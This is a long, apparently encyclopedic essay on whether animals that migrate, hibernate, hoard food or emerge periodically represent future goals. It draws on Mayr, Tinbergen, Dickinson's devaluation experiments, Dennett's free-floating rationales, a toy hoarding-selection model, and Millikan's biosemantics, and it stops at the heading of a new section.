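# Long-horizon animal behaviour without represented goals: migration, hibernation, hoarding and periodical life cycles

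## What it means for an animal to represent a future goal

Many animals do things that benefit them only much later. In its first autumn, when there is plenty to eat, a squirrel collects and hides food that it will need in winter, although it has never lived through one. The squirrel may represent the coming winter and store food because of it. Or it may have inherited the behaviour from ancestors that survived winters by storing food, without itself representing cold or hunger.

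Squirrels are a mild case. The delay between an action and its payoff can be much longer:

| Case | What the animal does | What it gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food hoarding (squirrels, jays, nutcrackers) | Hides nuts and seeds in autumn | Food when little else is available | Weeks to about nine months |
| Hibernation (ground squirrels, marmots) | Eats heavily and fattens before winter | Enough energy to reach spring and breed | Several months |
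| Salmon homing | Learns the odour of its home stream before going to sea | A way back to a stream where salmon can spawn | One to several years |
| Periodical cicada emergence | Feeds underground and comes up in the same year as its neighbours | Mates, and more cicadas around it than birds can eat | 13 or 17 years |

An action's *horizon* is the time between the action and the outcome that explains why the action occurs. Nobody disputes that the horizon is long in these cases, but it is harder to say whether the animal itself represents the outcome.

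### Two explanations of one behaviour

Natural selection can produce preparation without foresight. Individuals must differ in some trait, their offspring must tend to inherit the difference, and the difference must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose some squirrels in an ancestral population hid a few more nuts than others when the days grew short, and their young tended to do the same. More of the hoarders lived until spring and bred. After enough winters, nearly every squirrel hoarded, and none had needed to know what the nuts were for. *Instinct vs. Insight*, by the psychologists Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, gives an example in an organism without a brain. The gut bacterium *E. coli* encounters lactose before maltose as it moves through a mammal, and it switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before the maltose arrives. Strains that did this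 too early or too late left fewer descendants.

Past winters therefore explain the squirrel's hoarding, which is useful again because the coming winter resembles them. In *The evolution of foresight*, Suddendorf and Corballis point out that instinctive preparation works only as long as the environmental pattern persists, and that once the pattern disappears, an animal still fixed to it does worse than a flexible one.

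Biologists distinguish between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation describes how something in the animal produces the behaviour now. An ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured the behaviour in the animal's ancestors. The zoologist Ernst Mayr made the distinction standard in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), where he asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave two ultimate causes. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right stimuli. The screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution, so the owl stays. He also gave two proximate causes. The days had shortened past the point at which a warbler becomes ready to migrate, and the bird took off when a cold air mass with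 northerly winds came through that day.

None of the four rules out the others, though people have often argued as if they did. Mayr's example is the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who argued against the old idea that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb's evidence was that a tadpole fed on thyroid gland grows legs at any age, even when it is too young to live on land. Both explanations can be true, since thyroid gland sets off the growth and ancestors that grew legs left more offspring.

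Two years after Mayr's paper, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what causes it, how it develops in the individual, what its survival value is, and how it evolved. Textbook treatments such as Boise State University's *Tinbergen's Four Questions* classify causation and development as proximate explanations, and survival value and evolutionary history as ultimate ones.

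Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) criticise the distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, arguing that migration was an unusually favourable example for Mayr because a bird's migrating does not affect the seasons. Where selection comes from other animals, causes run in both directions. Peahens' preferences shape the peacock's tail, for example, and variation in tails shapes those preferences. Squirrels and hibernators look like the warbler, since winter comes whatever they do. Cicadas are probably different, because the safety of emerging in the seventeenth year depends largely on other cicadas emerging then too, which makes the behaviour part of its own ultimate explanation. This complicates the account of how the timing evolved, but it leaves open what, if anything, in an underground cicada represents the seventeenth year.

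Whether an animal represents a future outcome is a question about proximate causes, and the ultimate explanation looks much the same either way. Selection could have favoured squirrels that store food when the days shorten, or squirrels able to work out that food will run short. The evolutionary benefit and good sense of hoarding are therefore not evidence for or against foresight.

### What a represented goal is, and what resembles one

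An agent has a *represented goal* when one of its internal states stands for an outcome and guides its action because it stands for that outcome. Definitions in psychology are similar. *GOALIATH*, which sets out a theory of goal-directed behaviour, draws on Austin and Vancouver's definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states". *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* also requires the agent to know what its actions bring about in its present situation, and to use such representations to choose among them.

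The words "because the state stands for it" exclude states that merely vary with a future event. The warbler's physiology in late August varies with the approach of winter, and a physiologist could infer the season from it. But if short days and a cold wind would send the bird south even in a year when New Hampshire stayed warm and full of insects, then winter is not guiding the bird. To represent winter, the warbler would need a state that it uses as information about winter, so that other evidence about winter could change what it does.

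An animal can represent a future goal without picturing it vividly. Suddendorf and Corballis distinguish knowing that the sun will set from picturing a particular sunset. They call picturing particular past or future events *mental time travel*, and they found no convincing evidence of it in any animal but humans. An animal that knew only that food runs out in the cold would still represent a future outcome, without imagining a particular hungry day.

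Three other things can be mistaken for a represented goal. The simplest is a fixed response to a cue. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill, moving her head from side to side to keep it from rolling away. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway through, she completes the movement with nothing under her bill. Lorenz and Tinbergen found that she would also retrieve other objects placed near the nest, including cube-shaped toys. Suddendorf and colleagues interpret this as a behavioural programme set off by certain stimuli. Geese have the response because it helps eggs survive, but a goose need not be thinking of a gosling when she performs it.

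An animal acquires a habit during its own life rather than inheriting it. When reward follows an action, the link between the situation and the action grows stronger, until the situation alone triggers the action. The link contains no record of what the reward was. William James gives the example of an absent-minded person who goes up to the bedroom to change for dinner and ends up in bed, because each step triggered the next as it does every night, regardless of the plan to go to dinner. Habits can look far-sighted when the rewards that built them keep coming, but they cannot explain what an animal does in its first autumn, before it has ever received the reward.

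Set points resemble goals more closely. A *set point* is the value to which a control mechanism returns a variable. A thermostat with a set point of 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Animals regulate body temperature, and in many species body weight, in a similar way. Their behaviour adjusts to their condition, so a starved animal eats more and an overfed one eats less. The set point could even be said to represent a weight. But a mechanism that compares the present weight with a stored value does not represent the coming winter, for which the animal needs the fat, or the animal's survival until spring, even if the stored value rises every autumn.

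*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* reports that learning theorists treat reflexes, conditioned responses, habits and goal-directed control as separate controllers that cooperate and compete within the same brain. A rat that plans how to reach a food lever, for example, may still groom by reflex. Whether an animal represents a goal therefore has to be judged separately for each behaviour.

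### Dickinson's two criteria

A squirrel cannot report what it wants, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it represents a goal. The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his co-workers developed the two criteria that are now standard. An action is goal-directed if the animal is sensitive both to whether the action causes the outcome and to what the outcome is currently worth to it. In everyday terms, these criteria correspond to a belief about what the action does and a desire for the result.

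Experimenters test for the belief by breaking the causal link between action and reward without changing the reward. In the usual design, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then the pellets begin to arrive whether or not it presses, and the rat presses less.

Experimenters test for the desire by making the reward unappealing while leaving the link between action and reward unchanged. The classic example of this *devaluation test* is in Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind independently of the lever. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Then, with no lever present, the experimenters gave each rat an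 aversion to one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

The details of the experiment rule out simpler explanations. Rats in both groups had been ill, so general malaise cannot account for the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no food in the crucial test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by tasting the pellet they now disliked. An aversion learned elsewhere would not have weakened a pure habit, because a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing includes no information about the food. The rats must have stored which food came from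 pressing and combined that with what they had since learned about the food.

Rats do not always pass this test. After long training, lever pressing becomes a habit that continues regardless of how much the rat values the food. Dickinson argued that a thoroughly trained rat loses track of the connection between pressing and reward because it no longer experiences the two varying together, rather than because of the amount of practice itself. Short training in which pressing and reward are only loosely correlated has a similar effect. The same movement can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another, and an observer could not tell which from watching the pressing alone.

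In an exchange with critics, Heyes and Dickinson stressed the criteria's practical value over their logical force. They accepted that no one can test a single claim about an animal's beliefs in isolation, because a change in the background assumptions can always rescue it. The rat's pellet also comes soon after the press, so evidence that the rat represents the pellet does not show that an animal can represent something as distant as winter.

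### Three questions for the evidence

Researchers cannot use a salmon's home stream as the reward in a lever-pressing experiment. For behaviour with a horizon of months or years, they need evidence on three questions instead.

1. *Does the behaviour appear in animals without experience of the outcome?* If it does, neither habit nor memory of the outcome can explain it. Suddendorf and colleagues conclude from the young squirrel alone that instinct drives its hoarding. They are very likely right about squirrels, but the inference is a little quick. Mayr describes young cowbirds, which grow up in the nests of other species and seek out other cowbirds as soon as they are independent, never having seen one. If inheritance can specify something as particular as that, an animal might in principle also inherit a state that stands for an outcome it has never met.

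2. *Does the behaviour correct for disturbance?* An experimenter can move the animal, starve it or take away its stores, and see whether it makes up the difference. Correction shows that the animal has some target. It does not show whether the target is a weight now or survival until spring.

3. *Does the behaviour follow the outcome's value?* This is the devaluation test stretched over a long delay, and it has a complication that the rats did not raise. The value that counts is the value at the time of the payoff. An animal that stores less of a food it has just eaten its fill of is following its appetite in October, not its needs in January.

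The candidates predict different answers:

| What produces the behaviour | Appears without experience | Corrects for disturbance | Follows the future outcome's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to a cue | Yes | Little or not at all | No |
| Habit | No | Only in situations like those of its training | No |
| Set point | Usually | Yes, for the variable it controls | No |
| Represented future goal | Possibly | Yes, where the animal has the means | Yes |

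Only the last column distinguishes a represented future goal from a set point, and it is the hardest to fill in for a wild animal whose behaviour brings a benefit years later.

Researchers and philosophers have explained the long horizon of such behaviour in three ways. On the first view, only natural selection accounts for the future payoff. The animal responds to present cues, and its behaviour has what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a free-floating rationale, a reason that no one ever had in mind. On the second view, an organism can have goals without picturing the future, because an inherited programme or a control mechanism is enough to direct it towards an end. On the third view, some animals do foresee what they will need. Defenders of this view rely mostly on experiments with birds that hide food.

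## The view that only natural selection accounts for the future payoff

On the first view, there is a good reason for squirrels to hoard, but they are not aware of it. People who hold this view think that whatever goes on in a squirrel's head concerns only things close at hand, such as a nut and a place to bury it, and that natural selection accounts for the link between burying nuts now and having food the following February. The view doesn't imply that squirrels are stupid.

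### Reasons that no one had in mind

Dennett introduced the vocabulary for this view in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983). His main example, which William Benzon quotes at length in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015), is the broken-wing display. When a predator approaches the nest, the parent in some ground-nesting species acts as if its wing were broken, and the predator follows it away from the chicks.

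Dennett wrote out the reasoning a bird would need to deceive a predator on purpose. It would have to reason that the predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it, that the predator would chase an adult bird, but only if it thought it could catch one, and that seeing a bird that cannot fly would make it think so. Dennett considered it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. In his more realistic version, the bird sees a predator and suddenly feels a tremendous urge to do a silly dance.

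The reasoning is still sound, and the bird's behaviour fits it because birds that fooled predators raised more chicks. When an animal is too simple to have had a reason, Dennett proposes that we keep the reason and "pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype". He calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. In a later essay, *The Evolution of Reasons*, he compares these reasons to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them.

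A free-floating rationale can support predictions. Some moths have wing spots that look like eyes and frighten birds. Dennett expects no such spots where the predators are bats, which hunt in the dark. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post, applies the idea to ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The ants react to oleic acid, which decaying bodies release, without any concept of death or hygiene. According to the post, if decay had released some other chemical, ants would probably have evolved to react to that one. A reader objected that they might just as well have evolved a completely different way of keeping clean. This is a fair objection to the specific prediction, but in both cases hygiene explains the behaviour, and the chemical matters only as a sign of decay.

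According to the same post, an animal that knows nothing of a behaviour's biological function may still have a goal of its own. People, for example, often have sex without wanting children, and they can plan carefully to have it. Similarly, a squirrel might want to bury a nut, and even plan how to do it, without representing winter.

### Actual and imagined consequences

*Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, contrasts DNA with brains by tracing what happens after an animal eats something sugary in autumn. The animal digests the sugar and stores the calories as fat, the fat keeps it alive through the winter, it mates in spring, and its young arrive in summer. A brain could exploit this chain of causes by imagining it, but it would need to understand digestion, seasons and reproduction. Natural selection can favour the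 appetite for sugar without anyone imagining the chain, because the events actually happen. Animals that ate well in autumn left more young the next summer, and the young inherited the appetite.

Both methods have drawbacks. Selection needs many generations and many deaths, and it can only build in what stays true for that long. Yudkowsky gives the example of a nut tree's location. No single tree stands for the thousands of years that selection needs, so a squirrel has to find its own trees. A brain that accurately imagined consequences would not have to wait for them, but Yudkowsky thought that only human brains could manage chains of consequences this long. He accepted that chimpanzees can work backwards from a goal. In a 1970 experiment, they learned to choose between two keys, one of which opened the first of five boxes that led, key by key, to food.

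Most animals learn from rewards, which arrive much sooner than offspring do. On Yudkowsky's account, selection produced brains that find sugar and fat rewarding. An apple tastes good within seconds, soon enough for the animal to learn where to get more. Among its ancestors, eating food with that taste was associated with surviving the winter. If the reward were reproductive success itself, the animal would have to wait until next summer to learn whether it had eaten the right things this autumn.

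*Thou Art Godshatter* concedes that an animal could in principle be born with an explicit concept of reproductive success and a list of what promotes it. Such an animal would stop eating fat if it learned that fat had become harmful. Yudkowsky thinks this did not happen because selection makes small changes to what already exists, and brains that learn from rewards came long before brains that can reason about distant events. This argument about what evolves easily is much stronger against a concept of reproductive success than against a state that stands for "food will run out", which would be far simpler to inherit.

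### Acts that an animal performs once

To learn from a payoff, an animal must act, experience the payoff and then have a chance to act again. A periodical cicada comes out of the ground once, after 13 or 17 years, and dies within weeks. A Pacific salmon returns to its river once, spawns and dies. Neither gets a second attempt in which to use the result of the first. The monarch butterflies that fly to Mexico in autumn are also making the trip for the first time.

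The timing of the payoff strengthens the argument. The survival of its young explains why a cicada emerges, but cicada eggs hatch after the adults have died. Salmon eggs lie in the gravel for months after both parents are dead. Because the outcome comes after the animal's death, the animal could not have used it as feedback for any form of learning. The outcome affects only which animals exist in the next generation.

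For these animals the argument rules out habit about as thoroughly as an experiment could. Other kinds of learning remain possible. A young salmon, for example, learns the odour of its home stream before the journey, so the learning doesn't depend on the journey's success. For squirrels the argument covers only the first autumn. By its third autumn a squirrel has lived off its stores twice, and that experience may contribute to its hoarding.

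The argument also does not settle whether a salmon inherits a state that stands for its spawning ground, as Mayr's young cowbirds inherit something that leads them to other cowbirds. But selection would have had to produce that state, so selection accounts for the link between the behaviour and its payoff in either case. Evidence that the salmon also has a represented goal would have to come from behaviour that cues and inherited responses do not explain.

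### A model of hoarding

The arguments so far say that selection could do the work alone. A small model with invented numbers shows how, and how quickly.

Suppose a squirrel population contains two inherited types. Hoarders spend the autumn collecting and burying nuts, which exposes them to predators, so only 95% of them survive until winter. All the non-hoarders survive the autumn. In winter, 60% of the remaining hoarders survive, against 40% of the non-hoarders. The survivors of both types then have equally many young, and the young take after their parents. The chance of surviving the whole year is:

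- hoarders: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57
- non-hoarders: 1 × 0.40 = 0.40

The hoarders' relative fitness is 0.57 / 0.40 = 1.425, which means that a young hoarder leaves on average 1.425 times as many offspring as a young non-hoarder. If *p* is the share of hoarders in one generation, their share in the next is

*p′* = 0.57*p* / (0.57*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)).

The ratio of hoarders to non-hoarders grows by a factor of 1.425 each generation. If hoarders begin as 1% of the population, the ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to grow 99-fold before the two types are equally common. This takes ln 99 / ln 1.425, or about 13 generations.

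Now suppose that hoarders have reached 99% of the population and the winters turn mild, so that both types survive equally well. Hoarders still lose 5% in autumn, so their relative fitness is now 0.95. They fall to half the population only after ln 99 / −ln 0.95, or about 90 generations.

| Generations of harsh winters | Share of hoarders | Generations of mild winters | Share of hoarders |
|---|---|---|---|
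| 0 | 1% | 0 | 99% |
| 5 | 6% | 10 | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 30 | 96% |
| 13 | 50% | 50 | 88% |
| 20 | 92% | 70 | 73% |
| 26 | 99% | 90 | 49% |

Hoarding declines slowly because it reduces fitness only slightly when it is useless. In mild winters a hoarder's fitness is only 5% below a non-hoarder's, whereas in harsh winters a non-hoarder's was 30% below a hoarder's. After 50 generations in which the stores have made no difference, 88% of the squirrels still bury nuts.

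Real squirrels reproduce sexually and steal from one another's stores, and many genes probably affect how much they hoard, so hoarding would spread at a different speed than in the model, but by the same logic. No term in the model refers to a coming winter. The figures 0.60 and 0.40 describe survival through a winter that has already happened, and the share of hoarders changes only afterwards. The model also needs some hoarders to start with, because if *p* is zero it stays at zero, however many squirrels starve.

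The model does not show that the squirrels lack foresight. For the harsh winters, it would give the same figures if every hoarder buried nuts because it expected a food shortage. In the mild winters, a squirrel with that expectation could stop storing food once it had good evidence that there would be no shortage, while a squirrel that responded to short days would carry on, as would most of its descendants for dozens of generations.

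### Whether selection has a horizon

The model partly supports and partly contradicts the view that a squirrel responds only to the present and that only natural selection accounts for the payoff in February.

The view is right that selection can favour an act whose payoff comes much later in the life cycle. The product of 0.95 and 0.60 is the same whether winter follows autumn after a day or after six months. Long delays are a disadvantage in a growing population, because animals that breed sooner have grandchildren while others are still waiting to breed. But the cicada's 17-year delay does not hinder selection in the way it would hinder an animal trying to learn from the result.

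Natural selection does not resemble looking ahead when the payoff lies in later generations. Suppose hoarding were useless now but would save the population in an ice age ten generations away. Hoarders would still become rarer in every generation until the ice age came. Natural selection lacks foresight, as von Bülow (2014) writes in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, because change has to come by gradual improvement, and a population cannot get worse for a while in order to become better later.

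In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) quotes and agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin's statement that the dynamics of natural selection include no foresight. A critic had said that optimality principles predict that snails castrated by parasites will evolve the best response. Dennett replied that there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight." The snails might evolve that response, but the parasites might instead wipe out both the snails and themselves, or the two might continue in an unstable balance.

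In the same piece, he asked whether an intelligent designer is really so different, since some engineers work by habit and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. This understates the difference, because even a dull engineer can reject a bridge design that would fall down before anyone builds it. In the model, a winter changes the share of hoarders only after squirrels have died in it.

"Selection's horizon" is therefore acceptable only as shorthand for the delay between a behaviour and the past benefits that made it common. The coming winter cannot explain why an animal hoards now, and hoarding will be useful again only if the cue that starts it still comes before a shortage. Millikan makes the general point in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that an evolved mechanism works only under conditions that were common enough in the environment where it evolved.

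For pied flycatchers in the Netherlands, those conditions have changed. The birds winter in West Africa and return in spring to breed, and their chicks do best when they hatch in time for the few weeks when caterpillars are most plentiful. A bird in Africa cannot observe the weather in the Netherlands. Its departure depends on day length and an internal yearly rhythm, which used to bring it back at about the right time. As Dutch springs grew warmer, the caterpillars came earlier, but the days in Africa lengthened as before. Both and Visser reported in *Adjustment to climate change is constrained by arrival date in a long-distance migrant bird* (2001) that over twenty years the flycatchers had started to lay sooner after arriving, but not soon enough to keep up with the caterpillars, because they were not arriving any earlier.

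*Climate change and population declines in a long-distance migratory bird* (Both, Bouwhuis and colleagues, 2006) compared nine Dutch flycatcher populations. Numbers had fallen by about 90% in two decades where the caterpillars peaked early in the season, but only slightly, if at all, where they peaked late. The comparison is observational, but a cause that only killed flycatchers in Africa should have reduced both groups.

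Selection can eventually correct such an error. In *Evolutionary Response to Climate Change in Migratory Pied Flycatchers* (2019), Helm and colleagues compared captive flycatchers from 1981 with birds from the same German population in 2002, kept under the same artificial day lengths. The later birds came into migratory condition earlier in spring, which suggests that their inherited timing had shifted. The correction came after years in which late birds had raised fewer young. Dennett described adaptive mechanisms in general as lagging slightly behind reality, but the Dutch populations lagged more than slightly.

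### Treating selection as an agent

Dennett goes further than this view requires. He thinks that to understand evolution we have to adopt what he calls the *intentional stance* towards natural selection, which means predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considers this a trap. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which Veit (2021) discusses in *Agential thinking*, he grants that talk of agents and agendas can help biologists find ideas. But he thinks the habit is almost addictive, and that people who have explained something by a grand plan are reluctant to settle for a set of causes. He calls the result "Darwinian paranoia", a term he takes from Richard Francis.

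In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed adults a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and out of a box, and the viewers attributed intentions and goals to the shapes. Since people see goals with so little prompting, there is reason to be careful about attributing them to squirrels as well as to natural selection.

Dennett replied that he had expected many embarrassing examples from Godfrey-Smith but found none. Some biologists side with Dennett. Veit reports that Andy Gardner considers the agent an idealisation like those in any other scientific model, which has made sense of things that would otherwise have remained mysterious. David Haig is also convinced that agential thinking is important.

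Veit himself calls it a double-edged sword and largely sides with Godfrey-Smith, and he supplies the kind of example Dennett asked for. Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues (2014) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in beakers of broth. Some cells evolved a glue that held them together in a mat at the surface, where they could get oxygen. Mutants soon appeared that lived in the mat without making glue, and as they multiplied the mat collapsed. Biologists call such cells "cheats", which suggests a group is better off without them. But a cell without glue can also leave and found a new mat. Groups allowed to reproduce through the cheats ended up fitter than groups whose cheats the experimenters removed. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made this possibility harder to see.

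The example is good, but it concerns agential language about cells, and Dennett's critics also need an argument about selection itself. Veit takes one from Samir Okasha, who accepts that it is often useful for biologists to treat an organism as an agent if its traits all serve a single purpose. But Okasha wants to stop picturing selection as an agent, because this encourages people to think that evolution heads towards ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. The flycatchers and the model's leftover hoarders both support him. Someone who pictured selection as a planner would expect hoarding to disappear soon after it became useless.

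Von Bülow objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. People's beliefs are useful in explanations partly because they can be false, as when a driver crashes because he mistook the clutch for the brake. A less useful trait can spread by chance for a while, for instance when lightning kills the better-adapted animals, but over many generations a trait spreads because it helps its bearers to reproduce. That benefit is enough to explain the spread, so we don't need to add that Mother Nature believed the trait would help.

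On von Bülow's account, a belief of Mother Nature's would consist in one type surviving or reproducing better than the other. Such a belief would change in the first mild winter, when non-hoarders begin to do better. Almost the whole population goes on hoarding, as if someone still believed in a shortage, because its make-up is out of date. His objection therefore survives this apparent counterexample. He proposes replacing the intentional stance with a *selection stance*, on which we think of a process that filters a population for some quality, without any agent doing the filtering.

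Millikan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that nature represents nothing and that nothing in natural selection resembles a belief or an inference. She relies on the *design stance*, which means predicting that a thing will do what it was designed or selected to do. It makes excellent sense for a tortoise to grow a shell and pull its head inside when in danger, and tortoises have outlasted most other large animals this way without being clever. We can say what the shell is for without attributing beliefs to the tortoise or to nature.

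Dennett replies that without intentional language we would miss a real pattern and get lost in the detail. Millikan agrees that biologists must talk about functions to see some patterns, but she thinks they would miss none by giup talk of nature's beliefs. The hoarding model supports her, because it needs survival rates and inheritance but would gain nothing from an agent that wants squirrels to live until spring. Dropping that agent also weakens the first view very little, because its claim about the squirrel never depended on Dennett's claim about selection.

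### Whether the rationale is redundant

Benzon criticises the free-floating rationale itself, calling it "a useless reification". He agrees with Dennett that the bird can deceive a predator without knowing that it is doing so, just as, he points out, a rock can be hard without knowing that it is hard. For Benzon, the rationale is a concept in the minds of the people who study the bird. The concept corresponds to a real pattern in how parents, chicks and predators interact, and he sees no need for a further thing that exists independently of the concept and the pattern.

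Von Bülow thinks the rationale is real but nobody has to recognise it. He analyses the broken-wing display as a set of conditional statements. If a predator eats the chicks, the parent's reproductive success falls. If the parent can lure the predator away, the chicks are safer. If it can pass for easy prey, it can lure the predator away. These are facts about what promotes what, and they would hold even if no one had ever thought of them.

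The same can be done for hoarding. A squirrel with a store is more likely to live until spring, and a squirrel that lives until spring can breed. The rationale adds only that this is why hoarding spread, but that is a substantive claim, because hoarding has other effects that don't explain its spread. Squirrels fail to recover some of their nuts, and some of those nuts grow into trees. The trees feed hoarders and non-hoarders alike, so they give hoarders no advantage. In the model, doubling the number of trees that squirrels plant would not change the share of hoarders, but removing the danger of winter makes that share decline. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there was *selection for* surviving the winter but not for planting trees, although hoarding leads to both.

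Benzon is right that biologists can say all this without the phrase "free-floating rationale", and Dennett would lose little by admitting it. But biologists would still need some way to say that squirrels hoard because stored food helps them survive the winter, not because forgotten nuts grow into trees.

Sometimes no single reason explains why a trait was selected. Von Bülow imagines a population in which good eyesight once mattered mainly for avoiding predators and later more for choosing mates. During the change, eyesight may have been selected half for one and half for the other. Millikan describes a trait under pressures that alternate between ice ages and warm periods, until its form is a compromise that suits neither. If hoarding has a similar history, there may be no exact severity of winter that it prepares squirrels for.

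## The view that an organism can have goals without picturing the future

Natural selection favoured salmon that returned to their home streams because they left more young than salmon that got lost. An individual salmon also keeps heading for one stream and tries another route when something blocks its path, which that explanation leaves out. A stone rolling downhill does not do this, and some biologists and philosophers think the difference is enough to give the salmon a goal, whether or not it can imagine the stream. They disagree about what in the fish gives it that goal.

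### Goals in an inherited programme

A typical biologist's statement, according to Mayr (1985) in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, is that birds migrate to warm climates "in order to escape" the cold and food shortages of winter. Many biologists distrusted the phrase because it could suggest that the bird has a plan, or that next winter causes this autumn's flight. Mayr thought they should keep it. Saying instead that the bird migrates and thereby escapes the winter describes a benefit but doesn't explain why the bird migrates.

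To defend the phrase, Mayr used the word "teleonomic", which the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had suggested in 1958 for end-directed systems. The word let biologists recognise that a system is directed at an end without accepting, in words Hennig quotes, "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". They could call a migrating bird end-directed while denying that evolution has a goal.

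According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Mayr's version of teleonomy requires a process to stop when it reaches its endpoint and to follow an evolved programme, a set of instructions that encodes that endpoint. One of Mayr's examples is the salmon's homing, whose goal is to arrive at the natal stream. The programme exists before the journey starts, so no future event has to cause a present one. Some programmes are "open", meaning that the animal can add to them by learning. The salmon's must be open, since no gene could specify the odour of the stream where a particular fish hatches.

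Mayr did not think this kind of goal requires a mind. In his 1961 paper, quoted in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), he compared an animal acting on its genetic code to a programmed computer and called the result "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". He reserved the term "purposive behaviour" for animals that act on a mental representation of the goal, as he thought many birds and mammals do.

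If the goal is the point where the process stops, it often comes much sooner than the payoff. A squirrel stops burying a nut when the nut is underground, months before eating it. The warbler stops flying when it reaches its winter quarters, and the payoff, surviving until spring, comes later. Only the cicada's programme clearly has a distant endpoint, its emergence from underground in the thirteenth or seventeenth year.

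The philosopher Larry Wright drew a related distinction, between a behaviour's goal and its function, using freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial light suggested to him that their goal is a constant level of light, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees that goal and function can differ. The plankton track light, which happens to correlate with what they need, and the warbler may track day length in the same way.

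The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that Mayr's account is too broad. An inherited programme produces the knee reflex, but few people would say that a kicking leg has a goal. Nagel also complained that nobody can see the programme, so people who call a process goal-directed must be judging by something else. Okasha replies that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it one, which answers the second objection but not the one about the knee reflex.

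The word "encodes" raises a further difficulty. A list of left and right turns can lead a driver to a house without containing the address. Similarly, a programme could reliably bring a salmon to its stream even if no part of the programme represented arrival there. In Mayr's account, the fish contains the instructions, but instructions to do one thing after another are not in themselves a represented goal.

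Nagel preferred to define goal-directedness by what a system does. A goal-directed system must be able to reach the same state from different starting points and by different routes, and it must compensate when something pushes it off course. His example was the human body, which keeps the water content of blood at about 90%. He added a condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts. Unlike a genetic programme, compensation can be tested experimentally.

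### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan rejected Dennett's talk of Mother Nature's beliefs, but she thinks that very simple organisms represent things. In *Biosemantics* (1989) she uses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's field pulls these magnets towards magnetic north and downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them.

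On Millikan's theory, the magnet represents the direction of low oxygen rather than magnetic north, even though magnetism sets its direction. She decides what the magnet represents by asking what the rest of the bacterium needs it to match. Swimming where the magnet pointed helped the bacterium's ancestors only when there was less oxygen in that direction. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water and the bacteria swim up and die, the magnet has misrepresented where the safe water is, although it has responded correctly to magnetism.

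In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) she argues that the simplest representations describe and direct at the same time. She took the name from a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and also sends them there. The bees don't need separate states for the fact and the wish, or reasoning to connect them. Dickinson's rats, by contrast, evidently had a separate state for each.

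Shortening days give the warbler a state that fits this description, readiness to migrate. The mechanisms that start and steer the flight use this state, and flying south benefited the bird's ancestors when insects were about to become scarce in the north. On Millikan's theory, then, readiness describes the local food as about to run out and directs the bird to fly south. The shortening days cause the state, as magnetism moves the magnet, but the state is about the food. If an experimenter shortened the days artificially in June, the bird would be ready to leave, but its state would be false because the food would not be about to run out.

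The theory also gives a natural description of the Dutch flycatchers that now arrive too late for the caterpillars. On this view, the state that sends them north from Africa has become false about the caterpillars, which would be impossible if it were merely a reaction to day length.

This improves on the inherited programme, but it does not yet give the warbler a represented future goal. The descriptive side is about the future, but it presents a fact rather than something to bring about. The directive side represents, at most, being further south. The bird also can't use the description for anything except migrating, whereas a person who believed that food was about to run out could leave, store food, or stay after hearing that this year would be different.

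It is also hard to settle how far into the future the state's content extends. Karen Neander, another philosopher who ties representation to evolved function, argues that contents stay close to what a mechanism can detect. On her approach, the warbler's state would be about the shortening days. Even Millikan's approach leaves several possible contents, because the flights that helped came before a shortage of insects, the cold and the deaths of the birds that stayed. Okasha remarks that picking one effect from such a chain as the function is partly a matter of convention. If the same holds for contents, the warbler's evolutionary history does not determine whether its state is about next week or next January.

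### The cognitive light cone

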